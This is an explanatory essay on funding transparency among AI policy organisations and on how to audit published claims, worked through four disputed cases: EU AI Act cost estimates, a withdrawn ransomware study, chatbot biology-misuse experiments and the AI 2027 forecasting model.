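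A study should disclose its funding in its own text and name the original donor if the money came through another organisation. Even then, people who quote the study may omit the disclosure. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, cited a Google-funded paper to Congress without mentioning who had paid for it.

International bodies handle experts' personal interests in different ways. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and an IPCC committee reviews confidential declarations. They recommend publishing the declarations of UN panel members and setting rules on when members must stand aside. Abdalla and Abdalla go further and favour ending or severely limiting financial ties between companies and researchers.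 That would remove more influence than disclosure does, but researchers would lose money and perhaps access.

Three organisations with different outlooks show how far practice falls short. RAND is a general think tank, the UN panel advises governments, and the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University, where Tucker and colleagues work, argues for more attention to existing harms and existing laws. The table compares RAND's *Research Integrity* page, the panel's rules and first report, and the disclosure in Tucker and colleagues' article:

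| | RAND | UN panel | AI Policy Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders | Promises to name them in published research | Named | Names the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation |
| Amounts, dates and share of budget | No promise to publish | No amounts | None |
| Restrictions and rights over drafts | General policies on intellectual independence | No funding conditions; UN does not review findings | None |
| Authors' interests | Mandatory disclosure, but no promise to publish | Declared to the UN, not in the report | One author's past role on a UN advisory body |

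Tucker and colleagues ask the panel for the amounts and conditions of its funding but give neither for their own grants. Two more sentences would have been enough, since an opinion article needs less detail than a report to the world's governments. Tech Policy Press, the website that published the article, did disclose that it had received money from the Omidyar Network, one of the panel's funders. Any of the three may give more information elsewhere, such as in annual accounts, but few readers of a single report will look for it.

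Transparify rated think tanks around the world on transparency in the 2010s, awarding up to five stars. Think tanks that listed their donors but gave little or no financial information got two stars. The UN panel's first report would get about two stars on this scale.

*Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), a Quincy Institute report by Freeman and Cleveland-Stout, rated the funding transparency of 50 leading American foreign policy think tanks. It found 9 fully transparent, 23 partly transparent and 18 that did not reveal their donors. The Quincy Institute is itself a think tank and campaigns against military influence on foreign policy, so it has an interest in the subject. The ratings measure how openly each organisation discloses its donors, so they don't show whether a donor influenced a particular study.

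## Checking a published report: four disputed cases

Readers who can't repeat a study can still check much of it in an afternoon, using the report, its sources and a calculator. It saves time to work in this order:

1. Find the exact claim in the body of the report, since titles, summaries and press releases are often stronger.
2. Trace the claim to its data and redo the sum.
3. Check the definitions and the denominator. What counts as a case, and what is the percentage a share of?
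4. Look for a comparison group, or some other estimate of what would have happened anyway.
5. Ask whether the recommendation would follow even if the claim were true.
6. Look for later versions, replies, corrections and withdrawal notices.

Critics make mistakes too, so their objections need the same checks as the reports they dispute. The four reports below come from an industry-friendly think tank, a university group working with a security company, researchers worried about the misuse of biology, and forecasters who expect very capable AI soon.

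### What would the AI Act cost?

In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a report for the Center for Data Innovation, Mueller (2021) estimated that the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, would cost the European economy €31bn over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, added that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk AI system.

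The figures come from a study for the European Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated that bringing a typical €170,000 AI system into line with the Act would cost €29,277 a year, or 17% of its value. In one table, they apply that cost to every AI system in the EU, using the higher of two market forecasts. The table's figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3bn.

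But the Act's main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which Renda and colleagues assumed were 10% of the total. They also subtracted work that companies would do without the law, such as making sure that their products are accurate. Their tables give very different totals depending on what is included:

| Costs included, 2021–2025 | Total |
|---|---|
| Every AI system, with nothing subtracted | €31.3bn |
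| High-risk systems only | €3.1bn |
| High-risk systems, minus work companies would do anyway | €2.4bn |
| The same, plus the cost of certifying the systems | €4.4bn |

In September 2021, CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* called the €30bn figure grossly exaggerated, for the two reasons the table illustrates. It also pointed out that Mueller had attributed the numbers to the Commission's impact assessment, which doesn't contain the cited pages.

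Mueller had already answered similar objections from the Commission in an interview with Tech Monitor, calling the 10% assumption arbitrary and saying that the sectors covered by the high-risk category make up up to 35% of the European economy. CEPS replied in its article that the Act covers particular uses, such as software that assesses students, and not the whole education sector. Mueller was right that the share matters, and said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) that the debate "rests on what fraction" of systems count. But even a share of 35% would bring the total, including certification, to only about €15.5bn, compared with €2.2bn to €6.6bn for the Commission's expected range of 5–15%.

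Mueller also argued that if companies already do much of the work, the law is unnecessary. This argument has some merit, because a rule that changes nothing for a company brings no benefit at that company. The Commission answered that the public can't rely on companies' good will. Neither cost estimate can settle that dispute, because neither includes the value of preventing the harm the Act might prevent.

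The €400,000 appears to be the sum of the study's highest set-up cost, €330,050, and a year's maintenance at €71,400. Both figures are for a company with 100 employees and no quality management system (documented procedures for controlling how it makes its products). The study's first-year estimate for a company with 50 employees is lower but still a heavy burden for a small firm, at €216,000 to €319,000, or €159,000 to €202,000 if the company already has such a system.

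The study also has weaknesses. It values an hour of work at €32 and leaves out the cost of outside lawyers. Doubling every wage in the calculation would raise the yearly cost per system by 81%. That would be a large error, but much smaller than the sevenfold gap between €4.4bn and €31.3bn.

The Center's page still gives the €31bn figure without a correction. Five months after CEPS objected, the World Economic Forum (2022) published an article repeating the claim that the Act would add 17% to "all AI spending". A paper on the website of Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, changed "up to" €400,000 to "at least" €400,000. In March 2026 the head of an industry association published an article headlined *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). The text gives a cost of €3.3bn a year and doesn't explain the €31bn, so that figure may have another source.

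Nobody can compare either total with what companies spent, because the duties for high-risk systems had not taken effect by the end of 2025. Legislators have since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Did AI drive 80% of ransomware attacks?

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, reported on 2,811 attacks. Two of its authors worked at MIT's business school and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

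The paper's summary states that AI "drives 80%" of ransomware attacks, but the body makes a much weaker claim, attributing 80.83% of them to "threat actors utilizing AI". Under the second wording, if a gang once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all of its attacks could count, including those in which it used no AI.

The evidence that the gangs used AI is also thin. For Akira, which carried out 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025. The paper therefore uses a prediction about 2025 to classify attacks from 2024. Of the eight sources cited for the eight gangs, only the one on FunkSec has a title describing the gang as powered by AI. FunkSec carried out 74 of the attacks, or 2.6%.

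The denominator has a more serious error. The paper presents 2,811 as the number of all recorded attacks, but that is exactly the sum of the 2024 attacks it lists for ten "AI associated" gangs. Eight of those gangs carried out the 2,272 attacks that the paper attributes to AI-using gangs, and the other two, Play and Medusa, carried out the remaining 539. The 80.83% is therefore the eight gangs' share of the ten gangs' attacks, and it leaves out attacks by every other gang. The paper also gives the period as 2023–2024, but its count leaves out the 2,751 attacks that the ten gangs carried out in 2023.

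The data include no comparison with gangs that don't use AI, so they can't show that AI made attacks faster or more damaging. The advice to strengthen defences doesn't depend on the 80% figure and may still be sensible.

Sivesind reported in *When Ransomware Meets AI* (September 2025) that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic was based on comprehensive data. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the gangs, later called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He objected that the authors had no evidence that the gangs used AI. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* also quotes him arguing that investigators mostly trace break-ins to stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. This is better evidence than the paper's, but it isn't conclusive, since criminals can use AI to steal passwords.

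MIT Sloan removed the paper and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that the main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare. Those points are reasonable, but the paper's subtitle was "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". Even if most gangs use AI now, that would not make the 2024 percentage correct.

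### Do chatbots help people misuse biology?

Two preprints in 2023 warned that language models could give untrained people dangerous biological knowledge. Soice and colleagues had students without scientific training question chatbots for an hour (*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*). Gopal and colleagues gave hackathon participants two versions of an open model, one with its safeguards and one retrained to remove them (*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*). In both studies, the researchers judged that participants had obtained worrying information.

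Neither study had a group that used only the internet. The hackathon compared two models, which can show what removing the safeguards does, but not whether the retrained model was more useful than a search engine. Critics such as Stanford's HAI therefore objected that the marginal risk was unknown.

Gopal and colleagues can partly defend the lack of a control group, because the question in their title is about future models, and a control group for a 2023 model would not have answered it. But the experiment doesn't answer it either, so their conclusion depends on a forecast of what later models will be able to do.

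Other teams soon ran studies with an internet-only group. RAND and OpenAI each published one in January 2024. Anthropic reported another when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and the research organisation Active Site published a larger trial in 2026.

| Study | What participants did | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Small teams wrote plans | No significant difference in how viable the plans were |
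| OpenAI | 50 experts and 50 students answered questions | Accuracy higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
| Anthropic | Small groups wrote plans | Average score of 63%, compared with 25% |
| Active Site | 153 novices did practical laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% |

The two 2024 studies suggest that models at the time added little, although both were too small to rule out a modest effect. Anthropic found a much larger effect, but it measured written plans, and someone who writes a better plan may still fail in a laboratory.

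Active Site tested laboratory work directly. Its headline result is inconclusive because the percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is consistent with AI lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are weaker than today's.

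The critics were therefore right that the 2023 designs lacked a control group, but that flaw is not evidence that the danger is absent. To decide on safeguards now, policymakers need a controlled test of current models, and the null results from 2024 cannot replace one.

### Was the AI 2027 timelines model sound?

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, came with a forecast of when AI would surpass the best human programmers. One model behind the forecast extended the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. It gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the last.

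In June 2025 titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of the main objections was that this curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the time needed for *n* doublings is:

> *T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.9)

However large *n* becomes, the total can't exceed 10*T*. The curve therefore makes the starting point almost irrelevant. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 5 months:

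| AI's ability at the start | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| About 1,000 times weaker | 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| About 1 million times weaker | 30 | 150 months | 48 months |

On the accelerating curve, starting a million times further back delays the result by only 15 months. Such a forecast depends far more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the measurements. titotal also objected that a graph widely shared with the public did not come from the model.

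The forecasters had given reasons for expecting acceleration. For example, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish the figure of 10%. Eli Lifland, who worked on the forecast, publicly acknowledged and corrected some of the errors, but defended the model as a useful aid to judgement. In December 2025 the project released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up AI research less along the way.

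Later events moved closer to what the forecasters had predicted. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, all the authors expected that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

A forecast can come true even if the model behind it was unsound. According to METR, the length of tasks that AI completes half the time rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, or 4.75 doublings in 20 months. A steady doubling every 4.2 months fits those two points, and so does a curve whose first doubling takes 5 months and each later one 10% less time than the one before. Only the second curve reaches infinity, in 2029. METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months per doubling suggests some acceleration, but many other curves would fit that estimate too. The November forecast also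 rests mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company, so if the forecast proves right, that will not show the 2025 curve was sound.

The staff's record on shorter forecasts is good but mixed. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of them came 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 people who made predictions about 2025. The list includes only staff who agreed to share their names, which could make the group look better than it was. Two of the three had their worst results on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, where they expected more progress than occurred. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, so the contest can't show whose long-range forecast to trust.

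### Mismatched claims and untested assumptions

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), reduces the first half of an audit to three questions: what is the claim, what was tested, and do the two match? Its example is GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer such questions but poor evidence of general scientific reasoning, which would need to be tested in other fields and formats.

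They sort the possible mismatches by five kinds of validity. The ransomware paper lacks construct validity, because a gang's association with AI doesn't measure whether an attack used it. The 2023 biology studies have weak external validity (whether a result holds in other settings), because an hour with a chatbot is very different from months of practical work. The missing control group is a separate fault, which an auditor using only the brief could miss because none of its five questions directly covers control groups.

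Readers should also apply the brief's own test to its claim that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act "already uses benchmark performance" to classify risk. The article allows benchmarks among other tools, but its automatic trigger is training compute.

A check for mismatches works less well on a forecast, which may have no test to compare with the claim. Holland Michel (2023) offers a more helpful approach in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a Chatham House paper. Holland Michel asks policymakers to notice when a policy rests on an assumption without firm evidence, identify whom the assumption serves and explore alternatives. The paper applies this approach to four common beliefs, including that more data makes better AI and that states are in a race to develop it. The approach also suits the 10% speed-up in the *AI 2027* model and the 10% share of high-risk systems in the Commission's study.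 In both cases, it is useful to change the number and see how much the result changes.

The advice to keep testing assumptions also applies to sceptical ones, including one in Holland Michel's paper that later events have weakened. The paper cited driverless cars, which companies had not yet deployed at scale, as proof of AI's shortcomings and warned that AI might remain ineffectual in some uses for many years. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week.

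### How the errors were corrected

| Report | Time to a detailed objection | Response | What readers learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act costs | About two months | The author defended the estimate and the page still states it | Nothing on the report's page |
| Ransomware | Over six months | MIT Sloan removed the paper soon after the criticism spread | That an update was coming, but not what was wrong |
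| Misuse of biology | Within months | Other teams published controlled studies by January 2024 | What a better design found |
| *AI 2027* model | About two months | The authors corrected errors, then replaced the model six months later | Which criticisms the authors accepted |

MIT Sloan acted fastest once the criticism became prominent, but its note was among the least informative. Taking a paper down stops new readers from relying on it but makes the error harder to examine. The AI Futures Project took longer to replace its model but explained much more. The Forecasting Research Institute was quicker than the AI Futures Project, partly because it only had to correct the wording of its expert-panel question.

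Any comparison of these times has to account for the kind of error, because a wrong denominator takes an afternoon to fix and a missing control group requires a new experiment. The Center for Data Innovation had the easiest correction to make, since the figures for high-risk systems were already in the study it used. It could have kept its objections to the 10% assumption and published a range.

A good correction keeps the old version available and clearly marked, and states what changed and whether the conclusion still holds. The authors should also contact anyone who repeated the number. Sivesind's article appeared weeks before MIT Sloan withdrew the paper, so a reader who finds only the article has no reason to look for the withdrawal.
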